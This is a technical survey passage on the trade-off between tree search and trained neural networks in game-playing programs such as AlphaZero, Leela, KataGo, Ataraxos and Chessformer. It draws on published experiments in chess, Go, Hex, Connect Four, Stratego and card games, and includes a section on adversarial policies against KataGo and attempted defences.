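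The figures for AlphaZero and Leela have a different bias. Their developers chose networks fast enough to run many times per move, and would have chosen differently if they had wanted the best searchless player. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on the small games Connect Four and Pentago, and worked out the best network size for a given amount of training computation. If their formula carried over to Go, chess and shogi, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have been stronger for the same training computation with networks up to 100 times larger. It may not carry over, since the games and the type of network are different. Still, the same training computation could probably have produced stronger searchless players than the raw networks in the tables.

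### Rare mistakes

A player can choose well on almost every turn and still lose most games, because one bad move is often enough to lose. A small difference in error rate per move can therefore make a large difference in results, especially in long games. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a player makes a losing mistake on 2% of its turns. A chess game lasts about 40 turns per side, so the player's chance of avoiding such a mistake for a whole game is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. If search cuts the error rate to 0.2%, the chance rises to 92%. In a Go game, with 75 turns per side, a player with the 2% error rate has only a 22% chance.

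Chess puzzles can test whether search removes mistakes of this kind, because in each one a single line of play is much better than the rest. Ruoss and colleagues gave the players 10,000 puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the player found the entire sequence of moves.

| Network | Failures, policy alone | Failures, evaluator alone | Failures, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 43.9% | 18.0% | 4.4% |
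| Leela | 11.4% | 4.1% | 0.4% |

Search removes nine in ten of the puzzle failures of AlphaZero's policy and all but about 40 of the 1,140 failures of Leela's. AlphaZero with search and Leela's evaluator without it solve almost the same share of the puzzles and have similar ratings, which suggests that tactics account for a good deal of playing strength, though perhaps not all of it. A drop from 4.1% to 0.4% failures is small for a gain of 440 Elo points. Either the last few tactical mistakes are very damaging, or search also improves quieter decisions that the puzzles do not test.

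*Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the raw policies of KataGo networks with the move probabilities after a search of 100,000 visits. A late, strong network's policy diverged less from its search on average than an early network's did, but its largest divergences were more extreme. This fits the idea that the strong network needs little correction in most positions and a great deal in a few, although a large divergence does not show that the network's move would have lost the game.

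Search corrects a mistake only if some simulations reach the move that exposes it. Li and colleagues point out that a network may give almost no probability to a sharp refutation that rarely came up in its training games. Under the PUCT rule, an untried move's bonus is c × P × √N, where P is its prior and N the number of visits to the position. If the current favourite's mean result is higher than the untried move's starting value by d, the untried move gets its first visit after roughly

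N = (d / cP)²

visits, ignoring the favourite's own bonus, which is small by then. With c = 1.5 and d = 0.3, a refutation with a prior of 1% has to wait for about 400 visits, and one with a prior of 0.1% for 40,000. These are visits to the position where the refutation is possible, which only some of the simulations reach. A network that is ten times more confident in its mistake thus needs a hundred times more search to correct it.

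### Judging positions later in the game

Search can find the network's mistakes even though it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The usual explanation is that the consequences of a move become easier to see as the game goes on. If a sacrifice leads to checkmate in three moves, an evaluator that doesn't search has to recognize this from the current arrangement of the pieces. A search that looks three moves ahead reaches the checkmate and uses the actual result. Even when the game continues, the gain of a piece is easier to detect after the capture than before it, which is also why Shannon wanted to play out captures before applying his formula.

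Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, checked the evaluators of their Connect Four agents against a program that solves the game exactly. They ranked positions by how often the agents had met them in play. The frequent positions are mostly early ones, because lines of play branch as the game goes on, so each later position comes up less often. As positions became rarer, the time the solver needed for them fell exponentially but the networks' errors increased, so the networks were least accurate in the late positions that were easiest for the solver.

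At least in Connect Four, then, the evaluator's greater accuracy further down the tree cannot explain all of the benefit of search. Connect Four games last about 25 turns on average, and many simulations reach the end of the game and return an exact result. A search also compares many estimates before choosing a move, so it depends less on any one of them. In the opening of a chess or Go game, the end is too far away to reach, except for an occasional quick checkmate in chess, so the search can rely only on comparing estimates.

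Positions that seldom occur in the training games cause a related problem. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which examines every move regardless of its prior. Performance collapsed, even when they gave the program a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, trying every move once and choosing the one with the best value worked much worse than following the policy. They attribute this to the evaluator making larger errors after moves the policy would rarely choose, because the positions that follow are rare in its training data. Using the policy to guide the search reduces these errors by keeping it close to familiar positions. In chess, the ratings of AlphaZero and Leela show that the evaluator alone does better than the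 policy alone, so the severity of the problem varies between games.

Search adds strength only if the evaluator can distinguish good positions from bad ones. In the PPO experiment, the chess network gave nearly the same value to all quiet middlegame positions, so the search followed the policy's preferred moves and drew every game by repetition. Li and colleagues gave the same search algorithms an evaluator that a language model had written as ordinary code. With it, the algorithms scored 55% to 62% against the same code playing without search. Li and colleagues conclude that the evaluator limits what search can achieve.

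### One position or all of them

In a fraction of a second, search can find mistakes that training has not removed, because training has to prepare the network for every position it might encounter, while search only has to deal with the one on the board. AlphaZero's chess network has 27.6 million parameters and trained on 44 million games. At 80 turns per game, that is about 3.5 billion positions, which is more than 100 for each parameter but a tiny fraction of the 10⁴⁷ that could arise. An adjustment that fixes one position may make another worse. During a game, the program can use all its computation on one position and then discard most of the results.

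The Connect Four results support this explanation better than they support the idea that later positions are easier for the evaluator. Neumann and Gros found that training reduces errors on the most frequent positions first, and that larger networks have smaller errors. A network of limited size and training is therefore most accurate on common positions and weakest on positions that are individually rare, but any game is likely to include some of these rare positions.

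Neumann and Gros's 2022 results show that search can compensate for much of a learned policy's weakness. With 300 simulations per move, their largest Connect Four agents came close to perfect play. The raw policies remained far from the exact solver's choices, and the smallest networks' policies matched the solver less well than giving every legal move equal probability would have. The test was hard because the positions came from random games and only the fastest win counted as correct, so slower winning moves were marked wrong.

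A network trained on the results of searches retains part of the benefit of search even when it plays without searching. Hamrick and colleagues measured the contributions of search during training and during play separately for MuZero on eight tasks, ranging from Atari games to nine-by-nine Go. On a scale where an untrained policy scores 0% and the full program 100%, agents that looked only one step ahead in training and used no search in play had a median score of 46.7%. Agents that used the full search throughout training but played without it reached 90.3%. In most of the tasks, search helped mainly through training, but in Go and one other task it was also crucial during play. Comparing the same network with and without search therefore understates the total contribution of search.

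### Exchanging search for training in Hex

If training can absorb some of what search does, it should be possible to trade one for the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides. The game cannot end in a draw. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could study how the compute needed for good play grows with board size without any experiment requiring much compute.

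Jones trained AlphaZero agents with networks of different widths and depths on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The agents ran 64 simulations per move in training and in the first set of test games. On every board, strength rose steadily with training computation until it levelled off at perfect play. Before it levelled off, ten times the computation added about 500 Elo points, enough to score 95% against the agent with less. Doubling the computation gave a score of about 70%. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

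Jones then varied the number of simulations that the 9×9 agents used in play. To reach the same rating, an agent with ten times as much training computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much computation per move. This trade-off continued down to a single-node search, which evaluates the network once and looks at no later position, so on this board enough training could replace search completely.

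Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than during training, and was surprised at how easily one could replace the other. Jones's explanation is that computation during a game only has to optimize for one position, while training has to optimize for all of them.

The mix of training and search that uses the least compute depends on how much the program will play, because training happens once and search happens on every move. If training takes T units of compute, search takes s units per move, and the program will make m moves in its lifetime, the total is T + ms. At a fixed strength, multiplying T by 10 divides s by 15, so s is proportional to T^(−1.18). The total is then lowest when T = 1.18 × ms, which means training should use slightly more compute than all the searching the program will ever do. A program that will play billions of games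 should therefore be trained more, and search less on each move, than one that will play only a few matches.

At the rate Jones measured for Hex on a small board, a tenfold increase in training replaces a factor of 15 in search, and a hundredfold increase replaces a factor of 225. A program that searches 600 nodes per move would therefore need log 600 / log 15 = 2.36 tenfold increases, or about 230 times its original training computation, to play equally well with a single evaluation. AlphaZero evaluates 4.8 million chess positions at one minute per move, so it would need about 480,000 times as much training. These figures are only illustrative, because the rate may be quite different in Go, chess or shogi, or stop holding long before such amounts of training.

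Later work on other games found the same general pattern, but with smaller gains than in Hex. In Neumann and Gros's 2022 experiments, ten times the training computation added about 220 Elo points in Connect Four and Pentago, and about 150 in the African game Oware, where the largest networks trained badly. Neumann and Gros do not know why the gains in Hex were so much larger. They suggest that the cause may be the games themselves, or that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider while they changed only the width.

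They also gave fully trained Connect Four agents of different sizes the same amount of computation per move. Strength at first increased with network size, even though the smallest networks could run up to 100 times as many simulations as the largest. Beyond a certain size, strength stopped increasing, and that size was smaller when less computation was available. So when time per move is limited, giving up some search for a better network makes an agent stronger, but giving up nearly all of it does not.

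Language models allow a similar trade between training and computation per task, because they can produce a longer chain of reasoning before they answer. The parallel is looser, since they do not usually run a tree search with a separate evaluator. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) surveyed several ways of making the trade in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, they estimated that 10 to 100 times more computation per task can make up for about ten times less training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which also draws on Jones, equates ten times more computation per task with roughly 3 to 10 times more training. The two estimates are about the same.

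In MIRI's example from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a model needed 111,300 tokens of output to answer 70% correctly, and a model with a tenth of the training computation needed 1.6 million. MIRI describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14, or about 1.2 orders. That ratio is close to the factor of 15 in Hex, though one score on one test is too little to show that the agreement is more than a coincidence. If the factor of 15 is replaced by Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 10 to 100, replacing a 600-node search would take 25 to 600 times the original training computation.

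## Where search adds little or goes wrong

Go, chess and shogi suit search unusually well. The program has the exact rules, so it can work out which position follows each move, and both players see the whole board. Simulating a move takes almost no computation compared with evaluating the position after it. Every game ends in an unambiguous result, which the evaluator can be trained to predict.

Many other tasks branch as much as Go but lack one or more of these properties. Search is still possible in some of them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how MuZero removed the need for known rules by searching with a learned model. Hidden information has been a harder problem than unknown rules.

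### Hidden information and strategy fusion

In chess, a move is as good as the position it leads to, but in most card games a program cannot tell which position that is, because it cannot see the opponent's hand. One remedy is to deal the unseen cards at random many times, search each deal as if all the cards were face up, and play the move with the best average result. According to *MAPLE* (2026), this method has worked in several games but suffers from a systematic error called strategy fusion.

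Suppose the opponent holds one face-down card, equally likely to be red or black. The player can stop and take 0.6 points, or continue and guess the colour, scoring 1 point if right and nothing if wrong. Continuing earns 0.5 points on average, so the player should stop.

A program that searches sampled deals will choose to continue. The card is visible to the search in each deal, so it guesses red when the card is red and black when it is black. It always scores 1 point and therefore values continuing at 1. More samples do not help, because they all contain the same mistake. The search has fused two strategies, "guess red" and "guess black", into one that no player could follow without seeing the card. As *Combining Prediction of Human Decisions with ISMCTS in Imperfect Information Games* (2017) explains, the error then distorts the estimates for earlier moves, in this case the choice between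 stopping and continuing.

Information-set MCTS reduces the problem by building a single tree where each node represents all the deals that look the same to the player. In the example, each guess would average 0.5 and the program would stop. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) instead turns the cards face up later in the search, which helps most in games where strategy fusion does the most damage. Searching sampled deals also ignores what the opponent knows, an error called non-locality.

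*A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) tested search against a hand-written expert program in Gin Rummy, a two-player game of drawing and discarding cards to form sets and runs. A search that dealt the unseen cards at random before each simulation won 10% of its games with 10 simulations per move, 17% with 30, 21% with 60 and 26% with 120. When the same search could see the real cards, it won 41% with 10 simulations and 85% with 120. The best trained policy won 34% without any search and chose a move in 0.3 milliseconds, while the search with randomly dealt cards took one to two seconds with 60 simulations.

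Kelidari and colleagues attribute the fair search's weakness to strategy fusion. They point out that the gap between 26% and 85% does not measure that error, because seeing the opponent's cards is also valuable. Their search used an information-set tree, which should already reduce fusion, and the weakness has other possible causes. The search dealt the opponent's hand uniformly at random, ignoring whatever the opponent's draws and discards had revealed, and its win rate was still rising at 120 simulations. The study is good evidence that a simple search can be worse than a small trained policy in such a game, but weaker evidence about the cause.

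### Stratego with and without search

Stratego hides much more information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. The opponent can see where the pieces are, but not what they are until they fight. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements at more than 10³³, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The search methods that succeeded in poker need more computation as hidden information grows, which makes them unusable in Stratego.

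DeepMind therefore built DeepNash, a Stratego program that doesn't use search and was trained purely through self-play (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). Stratego players have to randomize because a predictable bluff is worthless, and ordinary self-play can then cycle through strategies without settling, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash's training method penalizes both players for departing from a reference policy. Once learning settles, the resulting policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In simple games this provably leads to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

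In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon and ranked third there. Sokota and colleagues think this result overstates its strength, because most strong players had left Gravon by then and only 25 people were in that year's final ranking. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met. So a policy without search had reached expert level, but not the level of the best humans.

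Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, does search. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Before each move, a separate network samples likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. For each candidate move, the program plays 40 turns ahead from these samples, using its policy for both sides, and averages the evaluator's estimates of the positions it reaches. It then shifts probability toward the moves that did better and draws its move from the adjusted policy. During these playouts, the policy receives only what the player to move would know, so it cannot make the impossible choices that cause strategy fusion.

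| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 2,095 |
| Search as used against Niemeijer | 2,218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent has been moving at random | 2,148 |
| Search with no penalty for departing from the policy | 1,733 |

In Stratego, search adds 123 rating points to Ataraxos, enough to score 67% against its policy alone. KataGo gained 1,762 points from 512 simulations. Randomness narrows rating differences in Stratego, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but the policy clearly accounts for most of Ataraxos's strength. Sokota and colleagues note that their search can improve play only to a limited extent because it imitates a single step of training.

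In the last row of the table, search makes a program much worse. In the playouts, the opponent moves according to the program's own policy. Without a penalty for departing from that policy, the search picks moves that exploit the policy's tendencies and fail against other opponents. AlphaZero's visit counts reflect a similar penalty, which weakens as the search grows.

Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per side, offers another comparison of play with and without search. The policy alone won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, scoring 55% against Niemeijer. The version with search later scored 67% against him. Fifty games are too few to be confident of a 12-point difference, although Niemeijer had the advantage of having already studied the program's style.

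### StarCraft, Dota and Generals.io

In the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, players see only part of the map and must make most decisions quickly, and simulating the games takes a lot of computation. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II and OpenAI Five reached superhuman level in Dota 2. Both were trained policies that played without search.

AlphaStar learned from human games, then played in a league that included agents trained to exploit the others. OpenAI Five played against current and past versions of itself and received hand-designed rewards during the game as well as a reward for winning.

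A later agent worked without most of this. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a policy for a simpler strategy game in which both players move at the same time every half second and most of the map is hidden. The policy trained for seven days on four GPUs, learning only from wins and losses against its current self. Running on a laptop processor, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, a hand-written program that tries about thirty plans every turn and tracks where hidden armies might be.

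These agents show that a policy alone can beat top humans in games with long-term strategy. But beating humans who have half a second to think does not show that the policy would play no better with search. Perolat and colleagues had considered search intractable in Stratego, but three years later a different kind of search improved on the policy.

### Planning in single-agent tasks

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that before MuZero, the most successful agents on Atari games were model-free, meaning that they had neither a simulator nor a planning procedure, though such agents were far behind in chess and Go. MuZero then overtook them on Atari with search, but experiments by Hamrick and colleagues showed that most of the benefit came from using search during training. For agents that played without search after training, using the full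 search only to choose actions in training raised the median score from 46.7% to 66.7% of full MuZero's. Using it only to compute the policy's training targets raised the score to 68.5%, and using it for both raised it to 90.3%.

Search during play was crucial in only two tasks, Go and Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-part pendulum. In the seven tasks other than Go, it improved the score by a median of 7.4 percentage points. Searching far more than in training did not help further. At 625 simulations per action, the median score was 4.7 points below that of the ordinary program, which used 10 to 50.

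Search may add little in these tasks because they seldom require looking far ahead. Even in Go and Sokoban, agents trained with searches only two steps deep learned reasonably strong policies. Errors in MuZero's learned model, which accumulate as a search goes deeper, are a less likely explanation. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the model with a perfect simulator, 25 or more simulations improved the median score by only about two points.

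Search also did not make up for gaps in what the agents had learned. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Search with a perfect simulator helped somewhat, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. The simulator could predict where each move led, but the agent still needed its policy and evaluator to choose among the results, and neither had been trained on the new mazes.

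### Blind spots that search does not remove

Go meets every condition at the start of this section, but search can still fail in Go if the evaluator has a large enough blind spot. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* demonstrated this by training a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, so it could predict KataGo's replies during its own search. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

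The adversary plays badly by normal standards and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo with a trick described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary places a group of stones, KataGo surrounds them, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not react, and loses all of it at once.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
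|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million simulations take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. By the Elo formula, the adversary's lead over KataGo falls from about 620 points at 4,096 simulations to about 160 at 10 million. KataGo gains roughly 135 points against the adversary for each tenfold increase in search, compared with 490 to 800 in ordinary play. The 135-point estimate is uncertain because it relies on only 50 games at the highest setting.

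Search helps so little because the evaluator makes the same mistake almost everywhere in the tree. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Averaging many estimates doesn't cancel the errors, because they are all too high. The danger shows up only in lines that reach the capture, and little directs the search toward those lines while every position looks won.

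An earlier adversary exploited a different weakness by tricking KataGo's policy into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but when KataGo did search, the adversary succeeded only if the search was very small. That fits the same explanation, because a search needs to look just one turn past the mistaken pass to find the actual result.

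The ring attack is simple enough for people to use. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that one of its authors, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The author also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

### Attempts at defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original adversary in 94% of games even without search. But after further training against the new network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

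Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tested two more defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how new or retrained adversaries, all using some form of the ring attack, did against each program.

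| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. More search helped considerably against some adversaries. One beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when that version used 512 simulations, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train the nine-round version. Defending against a known attack took little compute, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might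 eventually work. But finding the attacks is difficult, since the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side over the nine rounds.

The transformer result makes it unlikely that KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 removed the weakness by itself, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness. When both sides use the same network, neither exploits the blind spot, so ignoring a threatened ring rarely loses the game and the training data contain little evidence of the evaluator's mistake. The policy's training targets come from searches that rely on the same evaluator, so the policy learns the mistake too.

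## Networks trained to play without search

The raw networks of AlphaZero and Leela come from programs built for search. Other researchers have trained networks to play without search, or have at least tested them that way. The strongest of these in chess were distilled from a search. One team then trained such a network further through games in which neither side searched. Other agents have learned Go and smaller board games with no search at any stage.

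### ChessBench

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how well a network could learn to reproduce the results of Stockfish's search. They collected 10 million human games from Lichess and removed duplicate positions, which left about 530 million. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion of these estimates, called action values. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed 24 years to compute them.

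Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict the action values. The network receives a position and one move, and assigns a probability to each of 128 equal bins between 0% and 100%. The average of this distribution is its estimate of the move's value. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.

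Memorization cannot explain much of the result, since only 1.33% of the test puzzle positions also occur in the training data. The table compares the networks with two versions of Stockfish. One is the teacher, with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, and the other has 1.5 seconds for the whole position.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz rating against bots | Lichess blitz rating against humans | Puzzles solved |
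|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 2,054 | – | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2,259 | 2,156 | – | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 2,299 | 2,895 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 2,713 | – | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2,935 | 2,940 | – | 100.0% |

In the tournament, the largest network is rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 8.5% against it. The teacher itself was well below Stockfish's full strength. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the teacher uses roughly the same total time as Stockfish with an ordinary search, but it is rated 224 points lower because it spends as long on hopeless moves as on good ones. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would therefore have been weaker than Stockfish with an ordinary search of the same length.

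### Two ratings for one network

The same network is rated 2,895 against humans and 2,299 against bots on Lichess. The tournament figure is not independent evidence for the lower rating, because Ruoss and colleagues set the tournament scale so that this network's score equaled its rating against bots. The gap to explain is therefore between the network's results against humans and its results against bots.

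Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two rating scales may have diverged. Ruoss and colleagues suggest two further causes. First, humans tend to resign lost positions while bots play on, and the network is bad at finishing games. A checkmate in three moves and one in five both count as a 100% chance of winning, so the network's estimates don't favor the faster one. The network also receives only the current position, not the moves that led to it, so it can switch back and forth between winning plans until it draws or blunders. Second, bots may be more reliable than humans at punishing the occasional tactical mistakes that a chess master found in the network's games.

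For the Lichess games, Ruoss and colleagues addressed the first problem by letting Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves when both programs gave all five a win probability above 99%. The Lichess ratings therefore reflect some help from search, though only in positions the network was already winning.

Ruoss and colleagues describe a rating of 2,895 as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) use "master" instead in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings for equally strong players, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where players have hours for a game. Apart from blitz on Lichess, the only reported games against a human are five exhibition games against a player rated 2,100. In blitz, a human has only a few minutes for the whole game and cannot calculate much either, so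 the format favours good instincts.

### Chessformer

A network can also learn from the searches of a program like AlphaZero. Monroe and colleagues trained Chessformer, the network that added over 100 Elo points to Leela, on games that Leela had played against itself. A transformer with 100 million parameters had guided Leela's search of 600 nodes per move in those games. As in AlphaZero's training, the targets were the search's visit shares and the results of the games. Reusing old games avoids the need to generate new ones through self-play, which takes by far the most computation of any part of AlphaZero's method.

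ChessBench's transformers receive the position as a line of text and have to learn during training how places in the line relate to each other on the board. For example, opposite corners are far apart in the text but lie on the same diagonal. Chessformer treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and computes from the whole position how strongly each square should influence every other. In a test with small networks, this method scored 83 Elo points higher than a simpler encoding of the squares.

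Monroe and colleagues ran a tournament of searchless players and estimated the arithmetic operations each one needs per move. They set the rating scale by giving the largest ChessBench network its published rating of 2,299. The ratings have margins of error of 36 to 40 points.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
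| Chessformer, evaluator | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| ChessBench, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Convolutional Leela network, policy | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Convolutional Leela network, evaluator | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |

Chessformer's policy evaluates the position once and rates higher than the ChessBench network, which uses 56 times as much computation. Scoring every legal move with the evaluator adds 92 points to its rating. The figure of 152 billion operations assumes 20 legal moves per position, which Monroe and colleagues call a conservative estimate. With 35 legal moves, it would be 266 billion.

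Playing without search can therefore take as much computation as a small tree search. The ChessBench network uses as much computation to choose one move as Leela would use to evaluate 56 positions with Chessformer.

Ratings from separate tournaments are only roughly comparable, even with a common anchor. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, a convolutional Leela network rated higher than the one in this table, by about 200 points when choosing moves with its policy and 250 when choosing them with its evaluator. The networks may differ, but some of the gap could come from the choice of opponents.

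Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, tested an earlier version of the design with 243 million parameters. They report ratings of 2,347 when it chose moves by policy and 2,385 by evaluator. They also tested it on a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela was losing but could build a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. The network put 93% of its policy on the only move that draws and estimated the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish searched 11 billion nodes and rated the stronger side as winning by a wide margin, and it continued to rate that side as winning for over 100 moves. Fortresses are hard for search because nothing changes within any depth it can reach, but a network can learn to recognize them. Monroe and Chalmers selected this position to illustrate the network's strengths, so it does not show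 how often a network evaluates a position better than a deep search does.

### Further training in searchless games

Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search prepares a network poorly for playing without one. Visit counts record how often a search examined each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that will not search afterwards. The training positions also come from the games of a much stronger player. A searchless network makes different mistakes and reaches positions that the stronger player would have avoided, so it has trained less on them.

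They therefore took Leela's released Chessformer network and continued its training through games against itself without search. Let v(s) be the evaluator's expected score in position s for the player to move, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a move leads from s to s′, its advantage is

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Suppose the network predicts a score of 0.50 for its own side before a move and 0.40 for the opponent afterwards, which leaves 0.60 for its own side. The advantage is 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10, so training makes the move more likely. Training makes a move with a negative advantage less likely.

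This rule alone narrows the policy too quickly. After training without a penalty, the policy assigned 99.9% of the probability to a single sequence of four opening turns. Miłosz and colleagues prevent this by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original policy and the current one, the same kind of penalty that Grill and colleagues found to underlie AlphaZero's visit counts. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of a move that the original network considered promising approaches zero, but it does little to discourage moves that the original network ignored. The more common form of the penalty swaps the two policies, which allows the current policy to concentrate on one of the original's good moves and drop the rest.

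Training took 2,000 steps of 1,024 positions each, about two million in total. The version with the highest rating gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321, a score of 52%. Miłosz and colleagues note that this was the best of many configurations, so luck probably accounts for part of the gain. The version with the swapped penalty gained 16.2 points and scored 54.5% against the original, so the ratings do not show which form of the penalty is better.

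The tactical improvement is clearer. Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to between 94.7% and 94.9%, depending on how the program sampled its moves in training. On positions with a forced checkmate in four moves, it rose from 77% to 81%.

### Accuracy by mate depth

Forced mates are a useful test because their length is known exactly. The second column of the table gives the original Chessformer network's results. A position counts as solved only if every move the network chose preserved the mate.

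| Mate in | Solved | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Longer mates offer more opportunities for a mistake, but this explains only part of the decline. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the resulting positions are about as hard as the other mates in four, the network's accuracy on the first move is 58.0/77.2, or 75%. The last column applies this calculation to each depth. The estimate for mates in five is the roughest, since those positions come from a different set. Still, the first move is harder to find in longer mates, as one would expect if the network recognizes short mating patterns and has trouble when the checkmate is further away.

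Searchless training corrected only mistakes where the network had already ranked the correct move highly. In the 100,000 puzzles, the original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions, and the correct move was its second choice in 71% of them. The version trained with the penalty above corrected 29% of these second-choice cases, 11% of those where the correct move ranked third, and none where it ranked sixth or lower. It also corrected none of the 390 positions where the original network had given the correct move a probability below 5%. The training method can reward only moves that the network tries, and a network that does not search rarely tries moves to which it gives a low probability. A tree search would eventually try those moves.

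Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions, leaving out the test puzzles. It solved 96.8% of the 100,000 puzzles, far more than any version trained through self-play, but lost 258 Elo points. Against the original network it won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730. They attribute the drop in strength to training on a fixed set of positions from outside the network's own games. Every puzzle has a winning tactic, but most game positions do not, so the network may have learned to look for tactics that are not there. A high puzzle score is weak evidence of playing strength, at least for a network trained on puzzles.

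### Generating future moves without a tree

Some programs replace tree search with a fixed computation about future play. DiffuSearch, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses discrete diffusion over future moves. A diffusion model starts with a corrupted or random sequence and corrects it over several passes, so in chess the program can revise its current move together with the moves it expects to follow. Miłosz and colleagues describe this as an implicit search built into the policy. They group DiffuSearch with a 2025 program by Hamara and colleagues that selects moves using a learned map of how favourable positions are.

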